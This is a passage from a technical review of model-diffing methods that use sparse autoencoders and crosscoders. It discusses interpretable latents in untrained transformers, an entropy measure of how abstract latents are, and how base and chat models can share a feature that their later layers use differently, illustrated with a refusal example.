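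Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative to ordinary SAEs that predicts what it can of each activation from earlier tokens and encodes the rest with a sparse dictionary. It reconstructs Gemma's activations about as well as ordinary SAEs do, and its predicted part scored 0.75 with the slow signal. A version for two models could test whether ordinary crosscoders miss lasting differences between them.

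### Latents in untrained networks

In a synthetic pair, all the sparse structure comes from features the researchers planted in one or both models, but in a real pair, some of it comes from the text. The evidence is the study of untrained models mentioned earlier, now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which found readable SAE latents in models that had learned nothing.

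Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained and randomised models differed in how abstract they were. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, but in randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth, so their latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

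In a diff, a shared latent is therefore weaker evidence that two models learned the same thing. Both models process the same text, so they could share a latent for the word "river" even if neither had learned anything about rivers. Training a crosscoder on a language model and a randomised copy of it could measure this effect. Any shared latents would have to come from the text or the architecture, and their number would give a baseline for diffs of two trained models. The entropy measure could also help sort exclusive latents, because those tied to a single token are more likely to reflect the tokeniser than anything the model learned.

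### The same features, used differently

Even a perfect dictionary at one layer would describe only what the models represent there. The later layers, which synthetic pairs don't have, determine how those representations affect the output. Suppose the base and chat versions of a model both represent a harmful request along the same direction, with strength 2. The chat model's later layers multiply this by 3 and add the result to the score for "I cannot", while the base model's multiply it by 0.1. The score rises by 6 in the chat model and by 0.2 in the base model, so only the chat model refuses. A crosscoder trained on the earlier layer would correctly show one shared latent and no difference between the models, because their activations there are identical.

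This could easily happen in practice, because the Gemma and Llama–Qwen diffs all used middle layers. Minder and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers and left lower-layer representations largely intact. A diff at a later layer might show the result of the changed computation, for example as a chat-only latent that represents an upcoming refusal.

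The experiments that turn Gemma's base model into a chat model don't measure this either. Minder and colleagues always ran the modified activations through the chat model's later layers, so they tested how much of the difference was already present at layer 13, as measured through those layers. The reverse experiment would put the chat model's activations into the base model's later layers. If the output still resembled the base model's, that would mean an important part of chat-tuning changes how the later layers process their input.

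The steering test suggested earlier for shared latents could also reveal such a change. In the example above, amplifying the latent for harmful requests would make the chat model refuse more often but barely affect the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that establishing such differences in how models process information remains a challenge. An auditor who reads only the exclusive latents would not think to test the latents that reveal these differences, because those latents can have equal decoder norms and identical directions in the two models.
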